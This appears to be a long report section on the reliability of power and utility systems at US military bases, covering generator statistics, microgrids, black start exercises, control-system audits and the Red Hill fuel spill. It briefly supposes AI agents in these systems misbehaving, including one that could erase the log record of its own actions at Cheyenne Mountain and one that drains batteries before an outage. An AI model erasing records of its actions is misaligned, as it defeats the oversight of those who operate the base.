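The formula has a factor of 3 because any one of the three generators could be the one that fails. With *p* = 0.95, its terms are 0.857 and 0.135, which add up to 99.3%. Without the spare, both generators would have to start, and the chance of that is 0.95², or about 90%. The spare cuts the risk of failure from nearly 10% to less than 1%.

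Real generators start more than 95% of the time. In *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket (2020) of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimated that well-maintained diesel generators fail to start 0.13% of the time. A poorly maintained group in Hong Kong failed to start 1.65% of the time. Even at that rate, at least two out of three generators would start 99.9% of the time.

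The formula assumes that the generators fail independently, but contaminated fuel, a flood or one faulty controller could stop all three. If there is a 1% chance of such a shared failure, the 99.3% falls to 98.3%, so the risk more than doubles. A fourth generator would barely help. An agent in charge of all three would add to that shared risk, so its own failure rate would have to be far below 1%.

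### One generator per building, or a microgrid

DoD has usually relied on a single stand-alone generator at each critical building, sometimes two, and Marqusee and colleagues studied how long such generators keep running after they start. Their formula for a single generator multiplies the probabilities that it isn't already out for repair, that it starts, and that it then runs for *t* hours without failing. The last probability is *e* to the power of −*t*/MTTF, where MTTF is the mean running time to failure.

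How long a generator runs before failing depends heavily on maintenance. For 239 well-maintained generators of 10 to 2,000 kilowatts, the mean running time to failure was 1,662 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 1,180 to 2,410. For the 147 poorly maintained machines in Hong Kong, it was 61 hours. A well-maintained generator has roughly a 90% chance of lasting a week and an 80% chance of lasting two. A poorly maintained one has an 80% chance of lasting 12 hours and, by the formula, about a 30% chance of lasting three days.

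These figures are a better guide to long runs than the standard industry tables, which report failures per calendar year. An emergency generator sits idle for most of the year, so that rate can't show how it will perform when it runs for a long time. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, a journal article from the same laboratory, makes a similar criticism of the usual metrics. For the well-maintained group, the start-failure estimate is less certain than the running-time estimate, because the records counted start attempts for only 35 of the 239 machines and the researchers extrapolated to the rest. This matters little over two weeks, because most failures in a run that long happen after the generator has started.

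The researchers then modeled four bases. The smallest has a peak critical load of 1 megawatt across 8 buildings, and the largest has 20 megawatts across 160. Each base has either one well-maintained generator per building or a microgrid with one more generator than its peak load requires. The table gives the 90% confidence range for the chance that no critical building loses power at any point.

| Length of outage | Small base, one generator per building | Small base, microgrid | Very large base, one generator per building | Very large base, microgrid |
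|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 84–91% | 100% | 3–17% | 100% |
| 3 days | 60–78% | 99–100% | 0–1% | 100% |
| 7 days | 32–57% | 97–99% | 0% | 98–100% |
| 14 days | 10–32% | 87–97% | 0% | 91–98% |

The very large base does so badly because 160 separate machines all have to keep running, and a single dark building counts as failure. Counting the buildings that lose power is fairer to the old arrangement. After two weeks, the very large base would have lost power to between 21 and 40 of its 160 critical buildings. With the microgrid, operators would have to shed at most about 2% of the critical load, and they could choose which loads to drop.

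Much of the advantage arises because critical load is usually well below its peak. In the 10-megawatt case, 14 generators of 750 kilowatts cover the peak and a fifteenth is the spare. For more than 80% of the year, the load is low enough to leave five or more spare. A generator wired to a single building may also have spare capacity, but it can't supply other buildings.

A base can install two generators at each of its most important buildings, but a microgrid is more reliable. If the top tenth of critical buildings on the very large base each have two generators, the chance that all of them still have power after two weeks is between 36% and 76%. A microgrid can bring that chance close to 100% by directing its remaining power to those buildings. In the model of the large, 10-megawatt base, getting above 99% with generators at individual buildings would take at least four per building.

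The case for microgrids is therefore strong when only engine failures are considered. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out failures of the base's own power lines, physical destruction of the generators, and problems with fuel storage and delivery. All three are plausible. On some bases, local power lines are the main cause of outages. Mills and Judson, a Marine officer and a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, point to Tyndall Air Force Base, where the eye of Hurricane Michael passed directly overhead in 2018. Microgrids are also exposed to cyberattacks that cannot reach a generator with no network connection.

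By a rough calculation using the researchers' formula, a building with two well-maintained generators of its own has about a 97% chance of having power throughout a two-week outage. If the microgrid's cables and controls together had more than about a 3% chance of cutting that building off, the microgrid would serve it no better than its own two generators. This is the best argument for DoD's fallback requirement. A base that keeps its building generators after building a microgrid gets the benefit of sharing power without depending on it completely. If the base removes those generators to save on maintenance, every mission depends on one set of cables and one control system.

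Both designs fail if the generators are poorly maintained, and even a microgrid loses several of them within days. An agent that could only give advice but caught neglected generators early might therefore do more for a mission than one that scheduled healthy generators better.

### Paying for microgrids

The Army uses more installation energy than any other part of DoD. According to the American Security Project's *Enabling Factors for Achieving U.S. Army Microgrid Goals* (2023), the Army aimed to have a microgrid on all 130 of its installations by 2035, while the Navy required its installations to be able to operate off the grid for two weeks by 2025. If the Army had started with no microgrids in 2023, it would have needed to build about eleven a year to meet its goal, and the think tank concluded that the pace of design and construction would have to rise dramatically. The Army adopted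 the goal as part of its climate strategy, so a change of climate policy could remove it, but the legal duty to promote microgrids for critical missions doesn't mention emissions and would remain.

One of the main sources of money is the Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program (ERCIP). Each year the services and defense agencies submit projects to it, justifying them on the same form that DoD uses to ask Congress for construction money. A sample form in DoD's criteria, dated January 2022, is for a proposed microgrid serving hundreds of mission-critical buildings, which would take an estimated 25 years to pay for itself. Bases can also use ordinary construction funds, or have a private company or utility finance the work through a long-term contract.

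Because a microgrid can take a long time to pay back its cost, planners have a reason to make it earn money while the grid is working. Utilities may offer lower rates to customers that cut their demand on request, which a microgrid can do by discharging batteries or running engines. The income depends on many small scheduling decisions, so a supervisory agent is an obvious choice for the job. Environmental permits would limit its use of the engines, since many building generators may run only as backup, apart from limited hours for testing. Batteries have no such limit, so an agent could empty one to save money just before a blackout, a failure discussed later.

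DoD advises designers to decide which uses a battery will serve and how to manage its charge before they choose its size. A microgrid that relies only on renewable sources and storage must hold enough charge in reserve for an outage that begins when the sun isn't shining. The controller would have to enforce that reserve as a fixed limit that the agent could not change.

### Pulling the plug on purpose

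Calculations and drawings can't reveal everything that depends on the grid, so DoD cuts the power to see what happens. Section 2920 defines a black start exercise as one that ends the delivery of energy from outside the base before the backup generators are on. In many generator tests, the engine starts while the grid can still supply the load if the generator fails. In a black start exercise, the generators must start by themselves, take over the load and carry it until outside power returns. The exercise must also check the plans for continuing missions and identify dependencies between systems.

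Each military department must hold exercises on at least five installations a year through fiscal year 2032, for a total of at least 15 a year across the Army, Navy and Air Force. These exercises may not last longer than five days, and bases may leave out housing, shops and recreation facilities where that is technically possible.

The program began as research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. When Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on it, the Pentagon office in charge had held four exercises, costing $250,000 to $500,000 each. *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*, from MIT News, reports that the laboratory's researchers have since conducted dozens in the United States and abroad, and that they study a base's energy infrastructure closely before each one. The Army Corps of Engineers now leads the program, according to the U.S. Army's *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings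 Light to Readiness*, which includes a photo of observers in an airfield control tower at Fort Riley, Kansas, in April 2024.

Exercises vary in severity. In April 2019 the Army cut power to Fort Bragg, one of its largest bases, for about half a day. It gave residents and staff no warning, because staff who know the date can fuel generators and charge batteries the day before. DVIDS's *Fort McCoy holds Black Start exercise* describes a milder exercise at Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, where buildings with working generators operated as normal and other employees worked remotely. Security and emergency services were unaffected. Hunter Army Airfield in Georgia held a two-hour drill in March 2025 to prepare for a later full exercise, according to the EIS Council's *Why the World's Leading Organizations Run Black Start Exercises*.

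Remote work is a sensible response to a local outage, but it depends on employees having power and internet access at home. They would have neither in a regional blackout, so an exercise that relied on remote work would make the base look better prepared for one than it is.

The most useful public account of what goes wrong comes from an unnamed base with a microgrid, whose lessons DoD appended to its criteria. The main problem was outside the microgrid, in a number of communications nodes and servers that had no working batteries or generator. As a result, both the unclassified and classified military networks suffered widespread outages. DoD judged that losing power and classified communications at command centers would have significantly degraded operations if an urgent task had come up. The base had no standard contract for maintaining its backup batteries, and it was often unclear who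 was supposed to pay for or oversee the work.

Some of the other problems were administrative. Nobody had a list of critical facilities in order of priority, so responders reached important buildings late. False fire alarms disrupted missions and tied up people who might have been needed for a real fire. The lessons also include the need for more trained microgrid operators, since a long outage would last more than one shift. Old copper telephone lines still work on some bases when the power is out, and DoD advises bases to preserve them and tell staff about them.

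DoD recommends that operators get advance warning when a generator is about to shut itself down for a noncritical reason, such as a fault in its emissions equipment, and have a procedure for overriding the shutdown during an outage. The automatic shutdown is appropriate in normal conditions, but during an outage it could cut power to a command center to protect an exhaust filter. An AI agent that applied normal priorities in an emergency would make the same kind of mistake across more equipment.

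These results are consistent with MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Identifying gaps between requirements and capabilities*, which describes work at more than 30 installations, ranging from technical reviews to base-wide outages, and concludes that a power outage may severely degrade many operations. Neither source gives a rate, so they don't show how often a mission would have failed.

### What a short exercise can miss

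An exercise of a few hours is good at exposing a generator that won't start, a dead battery or a server that nobody knew was unprotected, but it will probably miss an engine that would fail on the third day. By the formula from Marqusee and colleagues, a generator as badly maintained as those in Hong Kong has about an 86% chance of getting through an eight-hour exercise but less than a 1% chance of running for two weeks. A base with one such engine would most likely pass the exercise and conclude that it was ready.

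With ten such engines, the chance that at least one fails within eight hours is about 78%, so a base-wide exercise is more likely to reveal poor maintenance than a test of one building. A longer exercise helps even more, because each engine would have only a 14% chance of surviving the full five days that the law allows. Even so, no exercise on the legal schedule can demonstrate the 14 days of endurance that the services require of their microgrids. Bases have to infer how a microgrid would perform in the second week from the first few days and from calculations.

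Fuel also runs out slowly, so if an exercise ends before the tanks are empty, nobody has to drive a truck around the base at night to refill the generator beside each building. Marqusee and colleagues consider refueling a potentially significant constraint on large bases with stand-alone generators. The lessons from the unnamed base include a recommendation to hold an outage of several days across the whole installation, partly to test refueling, and to simulate a failure of the commercial mobile phone network.

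A base with an AI agent in its microgrid could also switch the agent off before an exercise outage to see whether staff manage without it. Testing the agent's judgment would be harder, because a bad decision may do harm only in a rare combination of low fuel, a failed engine and an urgent mission. Deliberately creating that combination in an exercise would put the real mission at risk. Most of this testing would therefore be safer in a simulator, and the live exercise could be limited to checking that the switches and fallbacks behave as they did in the simulation.

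### A week on generators at Incirlik

After the attempted coup of July 2016, Turkish authorities cut off commercial power to Incirlik Air Base in southern Turkey. US aircraft were flying missions against the Islamic State from the base at the time, and it ran on backup generators for about a week.

A week without backup power would have been about 19 times the modern 8.76-hour allowance. Marqusee and colleagues estimate that a well-maintained generator has about a one-in-ten chance of failing in that time, so a base with a few dozen of them would expect to lose several. The host government had decided to cut off the power, a cause that planners tend to overlook. The lines outside the base weren't damaged, so repair crews couldn't restore service, and commanders had to plan their fuel without a utility's estimate of when power would return.

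DoD applies its microgrid criteria overseas only as far as practicable, taking host-nation standards into account. Bases abroad may therefore be the least free to build independent power, even if they need it most.

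## What auditors and inspectors have found

A black start exercise reveals equipment that fails when the power goes out, but much less about whether anyone knows what software the pump controllers run or whether the base employs someone who can update it. Most public evidence on those questions comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and DoD's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the department from within. The OIG now signs its reports as the DoW OIG.

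### Counting the systems

GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2015) examines how bases cope when their power, water, sewage or gas service fails. Auditors visited or contacted 20 installations in the United States and abroad. GAO chose some of them because they had suffered several disruptions or lost more than one kind of utility, so the group probably had more trouble than the average base.

DoD reported 180 disruptions of eight hours or more in fiscal year 2013, at an average cost of about $220,000 a day. Hazards such as mechanical failure and extreme weather caused the disruptions. At Naval Weapons Station Earle in New Jersey, the storm surge from Hurricane Sandy interrupted drinking water and wastewater service and caused almost $26 million in damage. Officials raised cyberattacks only as a possibility, saying that something like Stuxnet, the computer virus that destroyed centrifuges in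 Iran's nuclear program, could affect a base.

The count of 180 disruptions was too low because some installations didn't report every qualifying one and DoD left out failures in the utility systems it owned. Nobody can check compliance with the 99.9% availability standard now in law without better records.

In February 2015, none of the military services had a complete inventory of the control systems on its installations. They also had trouble finding people who understood both control systems and cybersecurity, and finding money for upgrades. Navy officials thought their service alone would need "billions of dollars" over 10 to 20 years, according to *Lights out?*, a GAO blog post about the study.

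GAO made four recommendations and now lists all of them as implemented. It closed the one on control systems because a DoD office sent the services a memo in March 2016 telling them to write plans for identifying and securing the systems. The recommendation had asked only for that instruction, so its closure doesn't show that any base finished an inventory of its control systems. DoD rejected another recommendation, to report failures in its own utility systems, but Congress then made that reporting a legal requirement.

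Roll Call's *US military bases lack digital security oversight, audit finds* (2019) reported GAO's finding that most of the military services did not monitor whether or how more than 100 installations used digital systems, such as electronic door locks, to control access.

The inventories have come slowly. The Army's engineering center in Huntsville, Alabama, awarded its first inventory contracts for the Army Reserve in fiscal year 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Huntsville Center expertise identifies, prioritizes operational technology risks*. For each device, the teams recorded who owns the system, what operating system it runs, when the manufacturer's support ends and how serious the cyber risk is. Smith (2026) reported in *Huntsville Center Completes Army Reserve Operational Technology Inventory* that the center had finished the Reserve by August 2026, covering more than 40 million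 square feet and nearly 10,000 devices. The Reserve, one part of one service, therefore had its inventory more than eleven years after GAO's auditors found none complete. National Guard assessments were still under way when the Army described the program.

The August 2026 memorandum from the Department of the Air Force requires each base to update its inventory at least once a year. The Air Force's civil engineering center collects newly published vulnerabilities and tells each base which ones apply, based on the hardware and software in its inventory. A base gets no warning about a controller that is missing from the list. The required detail also stops at Level 2, so the simpler networked controllers at Level 1 may not be listed individually. An AI agent that relied on the inventory to identify the base's equipment would miss any unlisted controllers too.

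The memorandum also tells engineers to list the control systems that missions depend on, but a footnote says further guidance on those systems is "forthcoming".

### Cooling at Cheyenne Mountain and Scott

The most detailed public account of such systems is nearly ten years old. DoD OIG (2017) examined the heating and cooling controls at Cheyenne Mountain Air Force Station in Colorado, which is largely underground, and Scott Air Force Base in Illinois. The office released its report in 2021 after a freedom of information request. The auditors chose the two sites based on how many Tier 1 task critical assets they had and how much harm losing those assets would do. They interviewed staff and tested selected safeguards from 13 groups in the federal catalog of security controls.

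Neither control system was connected to any other network. The auditors found that staff had not switched off unneeded connections, installed security updates as they came out or run routine tests for vulnerabilities. At Scott, contractors plugged their own company laptops into the system for maintenance, and nobody checked the laptops for malicious software first. A laptop that is also used on the internet can carry malicious software into an isolated control system. Researchers from Idaho National Laboratory had reported the same weakness in 2011.

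Nobody consistently reviewed either system's logs. At Cheyenne Mountain, staff with access could also delete entries, so an AI agent using one of their accounts could have erased the record of its own actions.

The people in charge of security told the auditors that they lacked the time, training or experience to do these jobs. One of them had waited ten months for the engineering center's advice on configuring the system. DoD had also never settled which safeguards applied to control systems, and the Air Force's guidance dated from 2011.

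A loss of cooling could shut down servers and disrupt the missions that depend on them. Another defense agency had reported in 2015 that losing the cooling at one Cheyenne Mountain facility would shut down critical equipment that supports the Missile Warning Center. DoD OIG did not report any attack on either system.

Scott and the Air Force responded quickly. Scott wrote a new security plan, which the auditors checked, and in February 2017 the Air Force issued a forerunner of its current memorandum. The present ban on vendor laptops directly addresses what the auditors saw at Scott. The Air Force also said it had secured money for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 to put full-time cybersecurity professionals at each base, who would keep inventories, manage the control networks and test the safeguards.

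### The assessments that Congress ordered

By then Congress had required DoD, in section 1650 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, to look for cyber vulnerabilities in its most critical infrastructure and develop strategies for reducing the risk. The Joint Staff, which supports the most senior US officers, listed 64 installations: 24 Army, 12 Navy and 28 Air Force.

Specialists from the National Security Agency assessed 29 installations for the Air Force between July 2019 and September 2021. Pandemic travel limits kept the Navy's teams away from four of the 12 bases on its list, and those four were among DoD's highest priorities. The teams assessed six others instead, for a total of 14 by November 2023.

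The Navy then did little with the results. DoD OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes "minimal progress". The auditors read all 14 assessment reports, visited two bases, toured two more by video and asked for proof of every repair. For some vulnerabilities, officials couldn't document the fixes they said they had made. For others, they had no written plan or didn't know the status. Often, the people who knew about an assessment had changed jobs and left no records.

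Unclear ownership was a large part of the problem. In 2018, two Navy commands signed an agreement that made one responsible for the cybersecurity of building and utility controls and gave the other the power to authorize them. The agreement didn't cover other control systems on the same bases. Even when people agreed on who owned a system, they sometimes disagreed about who should pay to fix it. An official in the office that ran the assessments also told DoD OIG that the Navy believed the law required it only to identify the vulnerabilities, but a DoD manual requires the Navy to fix them too.

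The Secretary of the Navy sent no comments on the auditors' four recommendations before publication. The Navy had made one change during the audit, in March 2024, when it began adding the assessment results to the tracker for its mission assurance program.

The Air Force did better, according to DoW OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026). Auditors visited five bases and at each one checked a statistical sample of the serious vulnerabilities that the base had reported as fixed or in progress, plus some they picked from those marked "other" or "not started". They confirmed that the Air Force had fixed some, partly fixed others and planned work on more, but had done nothing about the rest.

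At one base, the security manager's records also listed more vulnerabilities as fixed than the auditors could confirm. The auditors recommended that the base recheck everything a former manager had signed off. An AI agent that used those records to decide which systems were safe to connect to would have repeated the mistake.

The engineering center used the label "other" for vulnerabilities in systems that it didn't own, and assumed that the assessors had examined those systems by mistake. The owners included base security forces and the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the military's fuel. The center began telling most of them about the vulnerabilities only after the auditors raised the matter, more than three years after the last assessment. Until then, the people able to fix the vulnerabilities may not have known about them.

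Air Force management agreed with every recommendation and promised to finish the work between the end of September and the end of December 2026.

Less is public about the Army. Its internal auditors issued a report in December 2024, but DoW OIG reproduces only the recommendations, with the findings blacked out. The recommendations call for a permanent assessment program, a prioritized repair plan and a central system for tracking repairs, so the Army presumably lacked adequate versions of all three. A restricted GAO report of August 2021 covered every service. According to the summary in DoD OIG, the services collectively had not fully addressed five of six leading practices for managing cyber risk in utility control systems. DoD agreed with six of GAO's ten recommendations and disagreed with the other four.

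### Who is supposed to do the work

All five Air Force bases that the auditors visited in 2025 lacked staff with the cybersecurity expertise to fix the vulnerabilities. The bases blamed turnover, vacancies and inexperienced or unqualified staff, and relied on contractors to fill the gap. Eight years earlier, the Air Force had promised full-time professionals at each base. The promised funding ran only to fiscal year 2022, and DoW OIG doesn't explain what happened to the positions.

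The Air Force responded in 2026 partly by saying that its major commands, the regional and functional headquarters above the bases, fund and fill these positions, and that the engineering center does not. The August 2026 memorandum also spreads responsibility. There is no central program office, so each base must pay to fix its own vulnerabilities, including replacement hardware and software and staff training.

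Having each base pay for its own fixes makes some sense, because a base engineer knows which chiller matters. But a weakness that threatens a national mission then has to compete with leaking roofs for money in the local budget. The Air Force began forming a Cyber Resiliency Office for Control Systems in October 2024. The Department of the Air Force lets the office direct and influence how the service ranks these needs, but the base still pays for the fixes.

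Bases are short of maintenance money. GAO's *Installation Maintenance* (2026) compared what the services spent on upkeep with what DoD's own cost model recommends. In 2014, DoD set a goal of funding at least 90% of the recommended amount. In fiscal years 2021 to 2025, the Army, Navy and Air Force generally asked Congress for around 80%. The Marine Corps' requests fell from 80% to 40%, which officials attributed to a shift of money toward larger repair projects. DoD's estimate of its maintenance backlog rose from $137 billion in fiscal year 2020 to $285 billion in 2025.

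The auditors also contacted eight installations, all of which received less than the goal:

| Installation | Average maintenance funding, 2021–2025, as a share of the recommended amount |
|---|---|
| Fort Benning, Georgia | 83% |
| Fort Wainwright, Alaska | 78% |
| Naval Base Guam | 62% |
| Naval Station Norfolk, Virginia | 61% |
| Marine Corps Base Hawaii | 60% |
| Twentynine Palms, California | 59% |
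| Minot Air Force Base, North Dakota | 40% |
| Andersen Air Force Base, Guam | 37% |

Minot and Andersen, the two bases with the poorest maintenance budgets in the group, both belong to the Air Force, whose rules call for each base to pay for its own cyber repairs. Both bases are remote and may not be typical.

Technicians are also scarce. Minot needed 313 maintenance staff in August 2024 and had 247 available to work, or 79%. One site at Marine Corps Base Hawaii had a single plumber. Officials said a recent hiring freeze and federal workforce cuts had made recruitment harder. DoD agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one.

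### What a worn sensor does to a good controller

The maintenance auditors wrote about mold, pavement and elevators, but didn't count faulty sensors or valves. A base that postpones roof repairs probably postpones calibrating its thermistors too, but that is an inference. The condition of this equipment matters for any plan to automate, because a controller relies on its sensors for information and can act only through its valves and motors.

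The server room in the earlier example has a set point of 22°C. If its thermistor has aged and reads 3°C too low, the controller adjusts the chilled-water valve until the reading is 22°C, but the room is actually at 25°C. The operator's screen shows 22°C and no alarm sounds. A more advanced controller wouldn't help, because it would receive the same reading. A supervisory agent could make things worse. If it were allowed to raise the set point to 24°C to save energy, it would stay within its limit but the room would settle at 27°C, which a technician who walked in would notice within a minute.

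A stuck valve leaves clearer traces, because the room keeps warming even as the controller sends more current. Many controllers respond to accumulated error as well as present error, so the command climbs to its maximum and stays there. If the valve then breaks free, it opens fully and overcools the room until the accumulated error clears. Engineers call this windup, and well-designed controllers include a limit to prevent it.

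An agent running the chilled-water plant might respond to the same warm room by making the water colder. That could bring the room back to 22°C with the valve still stuck. Everyone would be satisfied, but the plant would have less reserve capacity on the first very hot day.

An advisory agent could help here. It could compare the thermistor with others nearby, or notice that the temperature no longer changes with a valve's commands, and request a repair. But someone still has to make the repair, and the request would have to wait its turn on a base that is short a fifth of its maintenance staff.

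The agent would also need to learn which repairs had worked. GAO tried to use a year of work-order records to measure how many jobs the services finished on time, but the data weren't reliable enough. An agent trained on those records to predict failures might mostly learn patterns in how staff recorded the work.

### How much the published audits can support

GAO's auditors treat what they heard at their eight installations as anecdotal. The other samples have similar limits, and none was a random selection of bases. The 2015 study favored bases with a history of disruptions, and the 2017 audit favored bases with many critical assets. The 2026 audit sampled vulnerabilities statistically, but only within five chosen bases, so its results can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole Air Force. The lists of critical assets used to choose bases in 2017 were also doubtful, because a 2013 Inspector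 General's audit had found that they were neither accurate nor ranked by the established criteria.

Redaction limits the evidence more than sampling does. Both recent Inspector General reports black out the names of the bases and nearly every count of vulnerabilities. The auditors judged that the Navy had made "minimal progress" and the Air Force "progress", but outside readers can't turn those judgments into percentages. The Navy might have fixed 5% of its serious vulnerabilities or 25%. There are good reasons to keep these numbers from attackers, but redacting them also prevents the public from knowing whether the problem is shrinking.

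The details are also old. The finding of unpatched computers at Cheyenne Mountain dates from 2016, and the recent audits follow up weaknesses that assessors found between 2019 and 2023. Some of that equipment has surely been replaced. Newer equipment has its own weaknesses, but no public audit describes them in comparable detail.

Auditors list missing paperwork alongside weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. At one base in the 2026 audit, engineers had no diagram of how data flows through their network. Its absence would make unusual traffic harder to spot, but would not give an intruder a way in. An outdated operating system is an exploitable weakness, but an intruder must still reach it. On a standalone network, that means getting into the building or compromising a device that someone will plug in.

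In 2023, the Air Force's internal auditors checked control systems more broadly, according to a DoW OIG summary. They reported poorly restricted access to components, missing software updates and untested recovery plans, but found no instance of an adversary getting in. That last finding is reassuring only if the logs were good enough to show an intrusion, and at Cheyenne Mountain in 2016 nobody was reviewing the logs.

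## Accidents and intrusions in the systems that serve bases

The best-documented recent failure of a base's utilities was an accident. In November 2021, jet fuel from the Red Hill Bulk Fuel Storage Facility in Hawaii contaminated the drinking water at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam. The Navy's instruments had recorded the fuel as missing six months earlier. The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the 6 May 2021 and 20 November 2021 Incidents* (2022) reconstructs both incidents in detail. Public accounts of intrusions are much less detailed, and they mostly concern civilian utilities rather than bases.

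### The fuel transfer of 6 May 2021

Red Hill's 20 underground tanks could each hold 12.5 million gallons of fuel for ships and aircraft across the Indo-Pacific. They sit about 100 feet above the groundwater. A tunnel beneath them holds the pipelines that carry fuel to the harbor, along with the sumps and pumps of a fire suppression system. The tunnel also leads to a well that supplied part of the base's drinking water.

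On 6 May, operators moving jet fuel for routine leak tests didn't follow the procedure correctly and created a vacuum in the pipeline. When they opened a valve at Tank 12, fuel rushed in, the vacuum collapsed, and a pressure wave shifted the piping and broke two joints. Tank 12's valves stayed open for about two minutes afterward, so the weight of the fuel in the tank pushed more out through the breaks.

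A worker on patrol heard a loud noise and found fuel spraying near Tank 20. The sumps in the floor were full. He also heard a pump running and assumed it was an ordinary sump pump, because he had never heard the fire system's pumps.

The fire system's pumps ran that evening. After a fire, they are supposed to clear fuel, water and foam from the sumps through a pipe to a tank outside the tunnel. The four pumps can each move 1,000 gallons a minute, so together they could have moved 19,377 gallons, the Navy's maximum figure, in less than five minutes. But the pipe dips before it climbs to the tank, and the dip can hold 30,000 gallons or more. The fuel stayed in the dip for more than six months.

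### Twenty thousand missing gallons

Tank 12's gauge recorded a drop of 19,866 gallons in 50 seconds. The next day, accounting staff found 20,139 gallons of jet fuel missing from the inventory. According to the U.S. Navy's findings, the people managing the spill were working with much smaller numbers.

| When | Estimated spill, in gallons | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May, evening | 1,000–1,500 | A look at the tunnel |
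| 7 May | 1,016 | Volume of the pipe above the one broken joint then known |
| 12 May | 557 | A steady level in the sump tank |
| 17 May | 1,618 | The same pipe calculation, after engineers found the second broken joint |
| January 2022 | 18,579 | The Navy's full investigation |
| April 2022 | 20,957 | An update to that investigation |

To reconcile the 1,618 gallons with the inventory, staff concluded that the other 18,521 gallons had gone into the pipeline and stayed there. People came to call this fuel "packed in the pipe".

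The explanation was impossible because the inventory system treats the pipelines as always full. Any fuel that later went into them would first have shown up as a rise in some tank's level, so a loss could only mean a recorded transfer out of the system, a faulty gauge or a leak.

The pipe calculation also wrongly assumed that fuel had drained from a pipe under no pressure. The Navy's chief engineer for facilities in Hawaii checked it in June and warned that it would be wrong if the system had been under pressure. Colleagues told him the pumps had been off. They had overlooked the open valves at Tank 12, which the fuel control system had recorded.

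The wrong estimate also seemed to be confirmed when cleanup crews recovered 1,580 gallons, 38 fewer than the calculated 1,618. The match was apparently a coincidence, since the crews were collecting what the fire pumps had left behind.

Staff did consider whether the fire pumps had run. A technician checked their controllers that evening and found them in automatic mode with no lights on, and the outside tank was empty. A contractor then looked at the panel that records the fire system's activity and found no sign of the pumps running. The contractor did not discover until after the November spill that the pumps' controller had not been communicating properly with the panel, so the lack of a record did not show that the pumps had stayed off.

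The sump was full of fuel that first night, which should have started the pumps. Either they had run, or the fire protection for a huge fuel store was broken. Both possibilities called for a closer look, and opening a drain on the pipe would probably have shown which was true.

Later reviews did not resolve the discrepancy. The officer who investigated for the Navy's supply command knew about the missing 20,000 gallons but left them out of his report because he didn't think they were relevant. An engineering firm hired to find the cause of the pressure wave listed Tank 12's drop in a timeline, but none of the technical staff who read it followed up. In August, a new commanding officer and a new fuels director asked about the figures and accepted the packed-pipe theory. On 26 October, the Navy told the public that it had recovered all but 38 gallons.

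An AI agent watching the tank data could have flagged the loss within a minute, but this would have gained less than a day, because the accounting staff found it the next morning without AI. An agent asked to explain the loss would have had the same evidence, a silent panel and an empty tank, and might well have proposed the same theory. The base lacked a rule requiring a physical search for the fuel before anyone could close a large inventory loss on paper. An advisory agent or a spreadsheet could help enforce such a rule by keeping the loss marked as unresolved.

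### From the fire system to the tap

On the afternoon of 20 November, a worker was driving a small train through the tunnel when its passenger cart hit a drain valve on the fire system's pipe. The pipe cracked and leaked fuel for 34 hours, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2024).

The pipe was plastic, although DoD's building criteria required steel. The U.S. Navy noticed this before accepting the system but kept the plastic because of the cost of replacing it. Navy investigators thought that a steel pipe would have been less likely to sag into the train's path under the weight of the fuel, and probably wouldn't have broken if the train had hit it.

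The first report described water leaking from a fire line. Workers there soon smelled fuel, and the deputy fuels director could smell it from the highway as he drove in. For hours, reports to senior officers still described the leak as water, or as water that smelled of fuel. The officer responsible for the base's water system learned only eight days later that the liquid was fuel.

The fuel ran downhill to two sumps near the well, and pumps in automatic mode began to empty them. Staff later gave conflicting accounts of when they had switched those pumps off. Officials believed that one sump drained to a leach field near a stream, and they checked the stream and found no fuel. In December, after clearing trees, they found that the sump emptied into a buried concrete tank, which contained traces of fuel and overflowed into the ground. They also discovered a drain under the tunnel floor that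 nobody involved in the response had known about. The investigators thought the fuel could have reached the well by several routes and left the exact one to a separate study.

The entrance to the well's pump station was about 380 feet from the leak. On the first night, a utilities worker opened the door, saw no fuel inside and left. The well kept running for eight days, although it supplied only about 15% of the system's water and the Navy could shut it off remotely.

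On 24 November, technicians took a routine sample from two feet below the surface of the water, where it could miss floating fuel. The laboratory reported no petroleum but estimated small amounts of three naphthalene compounds, which were left out of the reports to senior leaders. A resident complained of a chemical smell on the evening of 27 November, and 37 more calls came in the next day. That evening commanders shut the well because of the complaints and a smell in a few homes, before any test had confirmed fuel in the water. The investigators commended the decision. Rapid tests on samples taken that night came back negative because the only method available on the island was not sensitive enough.

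The next day, the base commander told residents that he and his staff were drinking the water. That evening, the state health department advised everyone on the system not to drink it.

ABC News reports that the water system supplied about 90,000 people and that some 4,000 families moved out of their homes. The military spent more than $220 million on hotels and the response, and Congress appropriated another $2.1 billion, partly to close the facility. Hawaiʻi Public Radio reports at least 6,000 medical injuries. In reports announced in November 2024 (DoD OIG, 2024), the Inspector General identified four occasions in November 2021 when the Navy could have activated its emergency plans and didn't. The Navy had also never told the state about the fuel missing since May.

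### A mission lost through a drain valve

The day after the pipe cracked, the base reported "No impact to mission". That may have been true that day, but on 7 December the Secretary of the Navy stopped all operations at the tanks. In March 2022 the Secretary of Defense ordered them emptied and closed. Most of the fuel had been removed by November 2024, when Civil Beat's *Navy Mismanagement Led To Red Hill Water Contamination Disaster* (2024) reported plans to close the site permanently by 2027.

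The Pacific forces lost fuel storage with a nominal capacity of 250 million gallons because of a political and legal decision, although the tanks still worked. A plastic drain on a fire system would probably not be on a list of task critical assets, because no mission depended on it.

The fire system connected the fuel to the drinking water, and the U.S. Navy's second investigator found that three senior commands held mutually exclusive positions on who was responsible for the system. The part that collected waste fluid went without maintenance for more than two years. The first investigator had thought the chain of command "complex but fairly well defined". The second investigator's view seems better supported, because no one both knew about the fuel and understood the well.

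This is a problem for the security criteria, which favor separate systems with few connections. An agent confined to the fuel system at Red Hill would have had no information about the well downhill. One-way links that copy fuel, fire and water data to a shared advisory screen would keep most of the protection of separation, but they would not have corrected the bad record from the fire panel.

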